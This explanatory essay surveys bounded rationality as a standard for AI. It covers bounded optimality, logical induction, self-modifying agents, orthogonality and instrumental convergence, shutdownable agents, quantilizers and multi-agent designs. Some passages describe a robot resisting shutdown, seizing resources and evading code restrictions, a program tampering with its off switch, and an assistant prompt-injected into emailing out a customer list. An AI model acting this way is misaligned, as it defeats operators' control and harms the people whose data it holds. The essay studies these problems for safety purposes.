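Seven is also the best number of samples only among programs that fix the number in advance. With slow machinery, a program could stop as soon as either reading had four votes. It would make the same decisions as the seven-sample program but need only about 5.4 samples on average. Whether a program is bounded-optimal depends on every program the machine can run, including ones its designer hasn't thought of.

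### Why the best program makes irrational choices

The best program for the fast sorter picks the worse-supported reading 30% of the time. It might read the same smudge as a 1 in the morning and a 7 in the afternoon. If it ranked three options by comparing them in pairs, with a 0.7 chance of ordering each pair correctly, its choices would form a cycle 21% of the time. A cycle would violate Transitivity and, in principle, expose the program to a money pump.

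If a regulator required the sorter to pick the better-supported reading at least 99% of the time, the sorter would need 31 samples for every letter. Each decision would be easier to defend, but with fast machinery the sorter would make 17 correct decisions per 1,000 units of time instead of 53.

The regulator might object that this calculation ignores the one-sample program's extra mistakes. If each wrong decision cancelled out a right one, the best fixed number of samples with fast machinery would be five. The sorter would still pick the worse-supported reading 16% of the time, and the 99% rule would still leave it worse off. If mistakes did much more harm, as they would in a machine that measured out medicines, the best program would take many more samples. The designer's utility function should settle how careful the program is, and a separate ban on irrational acts can only make the program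 worse than the best one.

Beliefs have the same problem. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), nobody should expect probabilities calculated with limited computing power to obey the laws of probability, because making them do so takes computation. A chess program may estimate its chance of winning at 50% and then, after another second of calculation, at 80%, although the position has not changed. I. J. Good called such estimates dynamic probabilities.

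Bounded optimality doesn't permit every inconsistency. A program that has ranked A above B and B above C could store those results and rank A above C without taking more samples, which would be faster and more consistent. A program isn't bounded-optimal if adding a quick check would improve its overall score.

### Finding the best program

Finding the best program seems even harder than finding the best action. Nobody could list all the possible programs for an 8-megabyte computer, let alone test them. If perfect rationality is an unreasonable requirement because it demands impossible computations, critics can argue that bounded optimality is unreasonable too, since it merely moves the impossible computation from the machine to its designer.

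Moving the computation to the designer still helps, because the designer can take months over it while no letters are waiting and then use the result for millions of decisions. The search is also easy in some cases. With 40 networks, there are about a trillion possible sequences in order of accuracy, but Russell and Subramanian's method finds the best one in roughly 40³ = 64,000 steps when arrival times are uniformly distributed.

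They also show that small errors in the parts cause only small errors in the whole. Suppose each network's accuracy is within 1 percentage point of that of the most accurate network with the same running time, and the designer's estimates of accuracy are off by at most half a point. The sequence she builds will score within 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2 points of the best possible sequence.

For harder problems, Russell and Subramanian propose a weaker standard, *asymptotic bounded optimality*. A program *l* meets it if there is some fixed number k such that, on all sufficiently complex problems,

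V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n) for every other program l′

Here kM is a machine k times faster than M, and V* is the program's lowest score across environments of complexity n. So the designer's program will do at least as well on kM as the best program does on M.

This lets a designer build good programs without knowing how much time they will have. She writes the best program she can for a deadline of 1 second, then for 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and the machine runs them in that order. Suppose the deadline turns out to be 10 seconds. On the original machine, the programs up to the 16-second one would take 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 seconds, but a machine four times faster finishes them in under 8. It then has an answer from a program designed for 16 seconds, which should be at least as good as the best answer the original machine could have found in 10. The same reasoning works for any deadline,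 so k is at most 4 if each program is the best for its own deadline.

Russell and Subramanian concede that strict bounded optimality is probably difficult to achieve for larger classes of programs. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi think it is the best framework they survey, but they report that the computer scientist Shlomo Zilberstein considers it hard to attain in practice. He would rather have a program reason as well as possible about how to allocate its own computing time.

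A regulator couldn't certify that a lending system built on a large neural network is the best program its hardware can run, but she could compare it with rival programs on the same hardware and reject it if one of them did clearly better. That is a much weaker requirement, and its usefulness depends heavily on whether her tests resemble the loans the system will handle.

### Beliefs that nobody can exploit for long

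Another way to avoid the search is to let the machine learn from its mistakes and require only that it stop making the ones it could detect. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applied this idea to beliefs about mathematics.

Their problem is the requirement that a coherent agent be certain of every logical truth. If the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from the rules of arithmetic, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of it as that 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit would more sensibly give 7 a probability of 10%.

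Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a stock market. A share in a mathematical claim pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise, so a probability of 10% is a price of 10 cents. The reasoner must buy and sell at its own prices, which it updates every day. It is a *logical inductor* if no trader with a strategy computable in polynomial time can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited loss. This test is weaker than de Finetti's, which rules out every Dutch book, because it rules out only the opportunities that a trader with limited computing power could find and keep using.

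Suppose the reasoner always values a share in "the next digit is a 7" at 30 cents, where the share pays $1 if the claim is true. A trader who sells it one share per digit collects 30 cents each time and pays out $1 about once in ten digits, for an average gain of about 20 cents per digit. Her profits would grow without limit, so a logical inductor must eventually lower the price to about 10 cents, assuming the digits have no pattern it could find.

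Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors learn many patterns of this kind long before they could check the individual cases, and that their beliefs become fully coherent in the limit. They also give an algorithm that simulates a growing list of traders, combines their orders, and looks for prices at which the combined orders can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) presents the theory more briefly and includes the theorem that, for any process that supplies the proofs, some program can meet the standard.

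The guarantees take effect very late. A reasoner could overcharge by 20 cents on each of the first million digits, lose about $200,000, and still be a logical inductor, because the loss is finite. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical. It uses resources inefficiently and doesn't decide what to compute next. *ARCHES* adds that the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation a particular task would need.

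### Choices that keep up with the competition

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) extends the approach of logical induction, a standard for beliefs, to choices. In its model, an agent faces a series of decisions. Each time, the agent picks an option, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1.

The agent has rivals, which Oesterheld and colleagues call *hypotheses*. A hypothesis is any sufficiently fast program that recommends an option and promises a certain reward. A *boundedly rational inductive agent* must meet two conditions:

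- **No overestimation.** In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. It can go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of the promises.

Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a sure payment x, which varies, and a bet that pays 1 if some remote binary digit of π is a 1 and 0 otherwise. Under standard decision theory, the agent should calculate the digit, which may take longer than the universe will last.

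One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly x. The payment always matches the promise, so the agent has no grounds for rejecting the hypothesis, and the agent's estimates must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, the bet pays 0.5 on average, which is more than promised, so the agent's estimates must also be at least 0.49. The same argument works for 0.499, 0.4999 and so on, so the agent must estimate at least the larger of x and 0.5. Since it can't overestimate, it must earn that much on average, which requires taking the sure payment nearly always when x is above 0.5 and betting nearly always when x is below 0.5.

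The theory also handles a problem that a perfect reasoner cannot solve. Suppose one option is worth 0.5, and the other is worth 1 if the agent's program rejects it and 0 if the program chooses it. A deterministic agent that knew all the consequences of its own code would know its choice in advance. Whichever option it was about to choose, the other would be worth more, so it should switch. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the 0.5 almost every time.

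Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction before every decision. Each hypothesis has some money and bids up to the reward it predicts. The winner chooses the option, pays its bid, and keeps the reward, so a hypothesis that overestimates rewards runs out of money. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so even a bankrupt one can eventually afford another test. The allowances shrink over time, which keeps these tests from reducing the average reward too much.

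The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it judges. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, except in trivial cases, no agent can meet the standard against every program that runs within a given time limit while staying within that limit itself.

In return, the agent gets long-run protection from money pumps and Dutch books. If it can quickly identify an option that always guarantees a certain reward, its average reward will eventually be at least that high. But the agent may lose a great deal first. It also considers only the reward from the present decision, so it may accept a good loan today that prevents a better one tomorrow.

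Oesterheld and colleagues contrast their boundedly rational inductive agents with Russell and Subramanian's bounded-optimal programs. A bounded-optimal program would perform well from the start, but designers usually don't know how to find one. They do know how to build a boundedly rational inductive agent, but it is required to behave well only in the limit. Oesterheld and colleagues say no theory can give the best use of ten hours of computing time for every problem, though such a theory would avoid both drawbacks.

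### Programs that rewrite themselves

Russell and Subramanian expected that some learning agents would have to rewrite their own programs as those programs became obsolete, but a machine that can do this might also make its program worse.

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues study this danger in perfectly rational agents. They imagine a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug in its text interface. By typing a certain command, it can replace its utility function with one that is always at its maximum. If the agent judges this change by the new function, it will make the change and stop trying to win at chess. It will leave itself alone if it foresees that outcome and judges it by its current function. The researchers conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if an agent anticipates the effects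 of each change and judges them by its current utility function.

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, showed that this reassurance fails for agents that make small mistakes. Their agent earns between 0 and 1 at each step and discounts the future by a factor γ, so a reward one step away counts for γ times as much as the same reward now. When it starts, its plan is worth at most ε less than the best possible plan. After t steps, the expected value it is losing from then on can be as much as

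min( ε / γ^(t − 1), 1 / (1 − γ) )

Suppose γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.1. The most the agent could expect to earn is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so it starts within 1% of that maximum. By step 23 it could be losing about 1, and by step 45 all 10.

Discounting causes this. A complete failure that begins at step 45 counts for only 10 × 0.9⁴⁴, or about 0.097, when the agent plans at step 1. That loss is within its margin of error, so it may adopt a plan in which it eventually turns itself into an agent that does nothing useful.

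Mistaken knowledge is less dangerous. If an agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is off by up to ε at each step, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), and this limit doesn't grow with time. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 0.2 at every step. Such an agent has no reason to make a change that looks bad under its slightly mistaken utility function.

Tětek and colleagues studied the worst case and don't claim that real agents would deteriorate this quickly. They assume that the agent can change itself in any way at any time, and that nobody can correct it. The result should worry designers who discount the future only because it makes planning easier, as they often do, but not designers who really value the distant future as little as the agent does.

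Bounded optimality deals with part of this problem because it scores a program on everything that happens while the machine runs, including what the program does after rewriting itself. If the designer's utility function gives later years their full weight, a program that ruins itself at step 45 gets a very low score. But her tests might miss it if they stop at step 40.

### Budgets for software agents

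These ideas have become more practical now that language models run for hours, calling paid services and starting other programs. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) uses Simon's bounded rationality as a foundation for designing such systems, with the slogan "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". In traditional software, an engineer can examine the rule for responding to each situation before anyone uses it. A modern agent works out its plan while it runs, so engineers have to evaluate whatever generates the plans, much as Russell and Subramanian evaluate a program instead of its separate acts.

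Foster proposes that an agent behaves correctly if its decisions are reasonable given the information, time and resources it had. This standard is vaguer than bounded optimality because it doesn't compare the agent with other programs, but it applies even when nobody could make that comparison precisely.

Operating systems usually control programs with limits. A program that uses more than its gigabyte of memory may crash. Foster argues that agents need budgets instead, covering money, time, computation and the risk of doing something irreversible, and that they should take these budgets into account when they plan. Suppose an agent that looks after a company's servers notices a fault. A $5 diagnostic test has a 10% chance of revealing a better repair that would save $200. The test is worth $20 on average, so the agent should pay for it. If a second $5 test has only a 1% chance of saving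 another $200, it is worth $2 on average, and the agent should skip it and get on with the repair.

An agent running short of money should also cut back before it runs out, perhaps by settling for a simpler repair. It may spend the money or delete the files before anyone notices a problem, so Foster wants the surrounding system to predict the agent's spending and intervene early. The paper sets out a research programme and reports no experiments, so it is not yet known how well language models can manage such budgets.

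## The view that rationality is the wrong thing to require

Bounded optimality, like the axioms of decision theory, leaves the designer to choose the goal. Critics of requiring rationality argue that we should first learn how to give a machine good goals, because until then, making it more rational mainly makes it better at pursuing bad ones.

Suppose training has left a lending program with two conflicting tendencies, one to approve people who can repay and another to collect late fees. Its decisions contradict one another, so it does badly on Andrews's tests. Further training could bring the penalty for incoherence to zero by removing either tendency. If only the tendency to collect late fees remains, the program is perfectly coherent, but its customers are worse off than before.

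### Intelligence in the service of any goal

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) defends the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that an agent's intelligence, whether high or low, puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. One of his examples is an extremely intelligent machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

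A Kantian will object that reason constrains ends as well as means. If Hooker and Kim are right that a machine acting for reasons can't act unethically, a truly rational machine built to count sand would never bulldoze a hotel to reach the sand underneath.

Bostrom replies that his thesis is about intelligence, by which he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. Given the choice, this man would accept agony next Tuesday to avoid a mild ache on Wednesday. Perhaps that makes him irrational, but he could still be superb at planning. Bostrom can therefore accept the Kantians' definition of "rational" and still warn people about the machine.

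Bostrom doesn't need to assume David Hume's view that beliefs alone never motivate anyone. Even if learning a moral truth gave a machine some motive to respect it, a strong enough desire to count sand could outweigh that motive. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) points out that this answer relies on final goals that are overwhelming and stay fixed as the machine changes. Bostrom claims only that such a machine is possible. People sometimes abandon their goals after thinking about them, and a machine might too.

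A requirement to be *substantively* rational would exclude the sand-counter, as the Kantian could still reply, but nobody knows how to build a machine that meets it. Andrews has written down penalties for incoherence that a developer could start using now, but the sand-counter could avoid all of them.

### Why a chess robot might resist being switched off

Omohundro (2009) argues in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, that even a machine with a pointless goal, like the sand-counter, probably wouldn't be harmless. He reasons that very different goals give a capable agent reasons to do the same few things. His example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess.

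The argument begins with self-improvement. If the robot can make its own code more efficient, it will play better in every later game, so it has a strong reason to make the change. But a careless change could alter its goal, and judged by its present goal, that would ruin all those games. The robot therefore has reason to work out exactly what its goal is and state it as a utility function that later versions will keep.

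A machine that can inspect its own code also has reason to remove its inconsistencies, such as circular preferences. In markets and in nature, rivals exploit such mistakes only once they have found them. The machine can look for every weakness that someone might exploit one day, and fix those that don't take too many resources to fix. Omohundro concludes that such machines will move towards maximising expected utility.

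A game-playing robot that reasons well enough will notice that it can't win while it is switched off, and that more computers and energy would help it win. So it resists its operators and takes resources from other people, although nobody gave it the goal of surviving or acquiring resources. Bostrom generalised this into the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which says that some intermediate goals, such as staying in existence and keeping one's present final goals, are useful for almost any final goal.

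Omohundro thought the obvious safeguards would fail against such a machine. If its designers deny it access to its own code, it will try to get around the barrier. If they give it an aversion to changing itself, it may build a second program to do the forbidden work.

Chess programs are far stronger than any human player, yet none of them resists being switched off. They search through moves on a board, and nothing in that search represents a plug or an operator. Great skill at pursuing a goal is therefore not enough to make a machine resist shutdown. The machine must also be able to represent its own shutdown as something that affects the goal. This doesn't refute Omohundro, who was talking about systems that choose among actions in the world and can model their own future.

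Many goals would then give the machine a reason to stay on. Suppose shutdown leads to one outcome, while staying on lets the machine choose among three others. If we assign values to the four outcomes at random, each is equally likely to be the best, so for three quarters of the possible goals the machine must stay on to reach the best outcome. In 2021 Alex Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*.

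Developers don't pick goals at random, however, and a result about three quarters of conceivable goals may be a poor guide to the goals that training produces. In his 2025 paper *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?*, Christian Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power helps with most goals, but doubts that it predicts much. Without knowing what an agent wants, one often can't say which of its options would give it more power. Tarsney thinks the claim is more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining almost complete power, which are the ones that worry people most.

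### Whether coherence implies a goal

Omohundro's argument depends on the claim that an agent that avoids waste has something like a goal in the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* is a well-known defence of the first step, that an agent which doesn't defeat its own purposes must have consistent preferences. Yudkowsky accepts that this doesn't determine what the agent prefers, such as whether it likes pineapple pizza more than mushroom.

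The AI researcher Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, shows just how open it is. Take any robot at all, and let h be everything that has happened so far and a be something the robot might do next. Define

U(h, a) = 1 if the robot would in fact do a after h, and 0 otherwise

If a utility function rewards a robot for doing whatever it was going to do, the robot always gets the highest possible utility. Even a robot that lies on the floor and twitches is an expected utility maximiser under such a function, though it won't take over any infrastructure. If every possible behaviour maximises some utility function, we can't tell whether a machine is dangerous from the fact that it maximises one.

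Andrews's tests rule out some behavior, but only because they assume what the agent cares about. Afriat's test, for instance, assumes that an apple bought in the first round is the same good as an apple bought in the third, and that more apples are better. Without such assumptions, no choices can be shown to be irrational. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home ends up where she started with less money, but the airline hasn't exploited her, because she wanted to see Paris.

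Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that coherence excludes no behaviour but thinks Shah should have asked which behaviours become more likely. She imagines an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for a membership whose extra classes she can't attend. Some strange utility function fits these purchases perfectly. But if the program actually wants its owner to have a gym, a better gym, and money, and has weighed them differently each time, then the program, its maker and its owner all have reasons to fix the inconsistency.

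Grace expects the repaired program to want much the same things as before, with less conflict. It will probably settle on a fixed value for morning classes and is very unlikely to come to value that exact sequence of purchases. An agent that no longer works against itself also gets more done, just as a car goes farther when the people in it stop arguing about whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. On this view, coherence makes a system that already cares about results pursue them more forcefully.

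Shah's logical point still holds, since Grace's argument depends on the system's initial preferences. But most developers train agents by rewarding results, so they are unlikely to get the twitching robot. If a system half-pursues something bad, Grace's account gives good reason to expect that requiring coherence would make matters worse, though it is unclear how much worse. Grace says nobody knows how strong these pressures are, and notes that people still make Allais's inconsistent choices after hundreds of thousands of years.

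### A way out of the money pump

*There are no coherence theorems* (2023), by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, disputes a claim common in writing on AI safety, that theorems prove an agent must maximise expected utility or else risk choosing a strategy that is worse by its own standards. Thornley examined the theorems cited for this claim and found that none of them proves it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't involve losses or exploitation. The Dutch book theorems do, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

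One reader of *There are no coherence theorems* complained that its argument relies on a narrow definition of "coherence theorem". The Dutch book theorems qualify if the term covers any result showing that agents who avoid a certain kind of self-defeat have a certain kind of consistency. That seems right, but it doesn't restore the claim about expected utility, which needs all four axioms.

Money-pump arguments are supposed to supply them. Thornley points out that Gustafsson's pumps for Transitivity, Independence and Continuity all assume Completeness, so they depend on the pump for Completeness.

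An agent with incomplete preferences has what Thornley calls a *preferential gap*, which differs from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either one if it gains a dollar. But if someone can't rank a Fabergé egg against her lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg probably won't make her prefer it to the album. She prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg alone, but has a preferential gap between each of these and the album.

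Call the egg with the dollar A, the egg alone A−, and the album B. A dealer offers her two choices, and she knows about both in advance:

```
First choice:    keep the egg and the dollar    ->  A
                 swap them for the album        ->  go to the second choice

Second choice:   keep the album                 ->  B
                 swap it for the egg alone      ->  A−
```

She doesn't prefer A to B, so she might swap A for B. She doesn't prefer B to A−, so she might then swap B for A−, losing a dollar for nothing.

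Nothing forces her to make both. Thornley proposes a rule against choosing any option that is worse than one you have already turned down. Once she has given up A, the rule forbids A−, so she keeps the album. She doesn't prefer A− to B, so she gives up nothing she wants by obeying the rule. Thornley proves that the same holds for any agent that has transitive strict preferences, knows what offers are coming, and can predict its own later choices. Under those assumptions, the rule protects the agent from every money pump for Completeness.

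The rule has drawbacks outside those assumptions. Suppose that after the first swap an unexpected fire destroys the album, and the dealer offers her the egg. The egg alone is worse than what she turned down, and so is having nothing, so the rule forbids her both to accept the egg and to refuse it. Thornley would say that any loss here comes from her ignorance, not her preferences. That is fair, but a machine in the real world will often not know what is coming.

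The agent also has to remember which options it has turned down. Two copies of a machine with the same preferences and options may have to choose differently because their histories differ, which would make it difficult for an auditor to test them for consistency.

Another reader who commented on *There are no coherence theorems* objected that Thornley needed a stronger case against Completeness, and against other ways of arguing that an agent without it can be exploited. Uncertainty about future trades may supply a different argument for something close to Completeness. A program might manage a museum's paintings and rare books with no exchange rate between them. Suppose it will soon get one of two equally likely offers: ten books for one painting, or ten paintings for one book. Neither offer on its own is better than refusing. But accepting whichever one arrives yields an average gain of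 4.5 paintings and 4.5 books, so the program should prefer that plan to always refusing. A program that follows the plan acts as if a painting were worth between a tenth of a book and ten books. More offers at closer rates would narrow this range, until the program behaved much as if its preferences were complete.

This pressure is real, but it depends on which trades the agent is offered, and it gives the agent no reason to form preferences between things it never has a chance to trade. Adam Bales's 2023 paper *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* also concludes that the argument from avoiding exploitation to expected utility fails. A machine has to cope only with the exploiters it meets, so a mail sorter that never trades with anyone can keep its circular preferences without being exploited.

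### An agent with no preference about when it stops

Thornley has since proposed using preferential gaps as a safety feature. The agent would care about doing its job well for however long it runs, but would have no preference between running for a shorter and a longer time.

A program that processes invoices might be switched off after one hour or after two. It could spend some of its time tampering with the off switch, which would make an early shutdown less likely.

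| Choice | Invoices if it stops after 1 hour | Invoices if it stops after 2 hours | Chance of running for 2 hours | Expected invoices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the switch alone | 50 | 100 | 50% | 75 |
| Tamper with it | 40 | 90 | 90% | 85 |

A program that maximises the expected number of invoices will tamper with the switch. Thornley's agent compares the two choices separately for each running time. Whether it stops after one hour or two, tampering means ten fewer invoices. The agent gives no weight to the extra chance of a longer run, so it leaves the switch alone.

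The program needs a gap in its preferences between runs of different lengths, rather than indifference. Suppose it were indifferent between a two-hour run with 100 invoices and a one-hour run with 50, and also between that two-hour run and a one-hour run with 51. By Transitivity, it would then have to be indifferent between 50 invoices and 51 in the same hour, so it would have no incentive to process the extra one. With a gap, which deliberately violates one of the axioms, it can prefer 51 to 50 and still have no preference between either of them and the longer run.

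The protection disappears if the agent loses nothing by tampering with the switch, because an agent with no preference between running for a longer or shorter time has no reason to avoid disabling it and may do so by chance. Such an agent also has no reason to spend effort on preventing an accidental shutdown, which could be inconvenient if the machine is expensive to restart. And it can do plenty of damage before anyone decides to switch it off.

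Whether training can produce such an agent is a separate problem. Thornley and four colleagues tested this in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2024). They trained simple agents to collect coins in small grids, where pressing a button delayed shutdown. Their reward function gave an agent less reward each time it repeated a recent running time, so the agents learned to vary between short and long runs while still collecting coins efficiently in both. Agents trained with an ordinary reward function didn't learn to vary their running times this way.

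These agents were tiny, and choosing at random isn't quite the same as having a gap in one's preferences. An indifferent agent would also choose at random, but adding a coin to one option would make it choose that option. Later commercial training may also gradually teach the agent to prefer longer runs, unless every stage keeps the unusual reward function. A company that trains the agent on long tasks will normally reward it for finishing them, and an agent that stops early finishes fewer.

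### Choosing well without choosing the best

Other designs weaken the maximising itself. In 2016 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor described the *quantilizer*, which starts from a distribution of actions that people already trust, such as the plans a bank's staff would suggest. It ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction q, and draws one at random. With q = 0.01, it picks from the top 1%.

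The reason for this is that a machine's utility function is probably wrong somewhere, and a maximiser will find the error. Suppose a bank wants to increase repayments. One in every 10,000 plans its staff might suggest would do $1 million of harm, perhaps by having collectors threaten borrowers' families. That plan would also bring in the most money, so the machine ranks it first. Assume the plans' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100.

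| How the plan is chosen | Average score | Chance of the harmful plan | Expected harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random from the staff's plans | 50 | 1 in 10,000 | $100 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 75 | 1 in 5,000 | $200 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 95 | 1 in 1,000 | $1,000 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 99.5 | 1 in 100 | $10,000 |
| Maximiser | 100 | Certain | $1,000,000 |

This is the worst case for the quantilizer, because the harmful plan is at the very top. In general, if the staff would suggest plan a with probability P(a), the quantilizer picks it with probability at most P(a)/q. Multiplying by the harm each plan would do and adding up gives

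expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the trusted distribution

At q = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 100 times the staff's. The designer doesn't have to specify the harm, because the limit applies to every kind, including kinds she has never thought of. Taylor also proved that no other method gets a higher expected score while guaranteeing the same limit for every kind of harm.

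Everything depends on the trusted distribution. If one staff plan in 50 were disastrous, the limit at q = 0.01 would be a probability of 200%, which is no limit at all. The quantilizer also can't propose anything the staff never would, so it won't invent a new kind of loan. A developer could replace the staff with a language model trained to imitate them, which would be much cheaper to sample from. But the guarantee would then be relative to the model, and the model might suggest terrible plans more often than the people it imitates. (Many developers already do something similar when they generate 100 answers and keep the best one. This makes any given answer at most 100 times as likely as it was in a single attempt.)

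The guarantee also weakens over a series of actions. Suppose a fraud requires two steps, and staff would take both only once in a million cases. A quantilizer that draws each step separately at q = 0.01 could multiply that probability by 100 at each step, raising it to one in a hundred. Applying the method to whole plans avoids this, but a trusted distribution is harder to get for long plans than for single steps.

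Competition is another problem, because a rival with a smaller q gets better results. In the table, moving from q = 0.1 to q = 0.01 gains only 4.5 points and makes the harm ten times as likely, so a sensible bank would stop at 0.1. But in fields where a few plans are much better than the rest, such as trading or drug discovery, most of the profit comes from the top 1% of plans. Companies in those fields would be under heavy pressure to keep reducing q, and choosing plans with a q close to zero is effectively maximisation.

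### Many limited agents instead of one capable one

Earlier theorists of bounded rationality mostly treated limits as an unfortunate fact about machines. *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, a recent preprint by Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, argues for imposing them on purpose. It proposes that developers build systems out of many specialised agents, each restricted in what it can see, do and spend. Firms and scientific communities already work like this, with no single employee able to design, build and sell an aeroplane.

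Their example of what to avoid is an office assistant that can read private data, read untrusted web pages and send messages to anyone. A malicious web page could contain instructions to email the customer list to a stranger, and the assistant would have the access it needed to do so. If one agent reads the web, another handles the data, and a third sends messages only in a fixed format, the same attack has to get past all three. Engineers can also record what the agents send one another, which is much easier to inspect than the activity inside a large neural network.

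This answer to Omohundro differs from Thornley's and Taylor's. It leaves each agent free to pursue its task as rationally as it can, but tries to ensure that none has the abilities or permissions to seek power in doing so. Omohundro would presumably say that a clever enough agent will try to get around its restrictions. Hyland and colleagues expect narrow agents to be less likely to scheme because they are less capable of it, so the proposal works best if the agents really are narrow, and would achieve little if they were highly capable general models assigned narrow roles.

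Hyland and colleagues raise several objections themselves. Someone has to divide up the work, and if a single powerful agent with access to everything does this, that agent becomes the dangerous system. They suggest giving the coordinator narrow powers too, or having several coordinators that check one another. Some tasks, such as open-ended research, may not divide neatly. The planning and persuasion that make an agent useful are often what would make it dangerous, so designers can't always remove the danger and keep the usefulness. Groups can also behave in ways that nobody could predict from their members.

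Checking also helps less if the agents tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose one agent proposes payments, another approves them, and each misses one fraudulent invoice in 100. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one fraudulent invoice in 10,000. But two copies of the same language model with different instructions may miss the same invoices, and then the second check adds almost nothing.

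Hyland and colleagues accept that their systems would have less general ability for the same amount of computation, and they consider this trade-off well worth making. A company racing to release the most capable assistant may not agree. The researchers expect regulation to help, because the heaviest duties in the European Union's AI Act fall on general-purpose models, which gives companies some reason to build narrower ones. The researchers haven't yet tested whether a system built this way is safer than a single model doing the same work.

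## Whether human biases are faults that a machine could be spared

A regulator who can't yet specify good goals for a lending program might still want it to be free of the mistakes that human loan officers make. That is reasonable if the mistakes are simply defects, but psychologists disagree about whether they are. If a bias is an unavoidable result of deciding quickly or from little evidence, a machine that decides under the same conditions may have it too.

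### Two experiments

In the 1970s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued that people make uncertain judgements with *heuristics*, quick rules that usually work but go wrong in predictable ways. For one experiment, published in 1974, they rigged a wheel of fortune to stop at either 10 or 65 and spun it in front of each participant. They asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

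Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the number they have just considered, called the *anchor*, and adjust it towards something more plausible, but usually stop too soon.

In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked two groups of people how to respond to a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. The first group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72% took the certain option. The second group chose between 400 people dying for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would, and 78% took the gamble.

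Both groups had the same options, since 400 deaths out of 600 leave 200 survivors. The expected number of deaths is 400 under either option, so it is coherent to prefer either one, but not to switch because the wording has changed. Psychologists call such a switch a *framing effect*. Some participants may have understood "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain option better than the gamble in the first version, but Tversky and Kahneman took the reversal as evidence that people respond to descriptions as well as to outcomes.

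### When ignoring information helps

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objects that Tversky and Kahneman measured people against the wrong standard. He argues that a rule is good or bad only in relation to the environment where someone uses it, a view he calls *ecological rationality*. A rule that ignores most of the available information can be more accurate than one that uses all of it.

In investment, for example, Harry Markowitz worked out in 1952 how to divide money among assets if an investor cares only about the average and variance of her return. A cruder rule puts an equal share, 1/N, into each of N assets. *1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006) compared this equal split with 14 models of optimal investment, several designed to cope with unreliable data. It used seven sets of monthly returns and tested each model on later months that had not been used to fit it. None of the 14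 was consistently better than the equal split on return relative to risk, the value of the return to a cautious investor, or the amount of trading.

The models lost their advantage because they had to estimate so much. With 25 assets, an investor using Markowitz's rule needs 25 average returns, 25 variances, and 300 covariances, which measure how each pair of assets moves together. The equal split needs no estimates. Small errors can also have enormous effects. For two equally volatile assets with average returns m₁ and m₂ and a correlation of r, the optimal share of the first is

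(m₁ − r × m₂) / ((1 − r) × (m₁ + m₂))

In DeMiguel and colleagues' example, both assets really return 8% a year and their correlation is 0.99. The formula correctly puts half the money in each. But if the investor overestimates the first return by one percentage point, the formula puts 635% of her wealth into the first asset and sells short 535% of her wealth in the second to pay for it.

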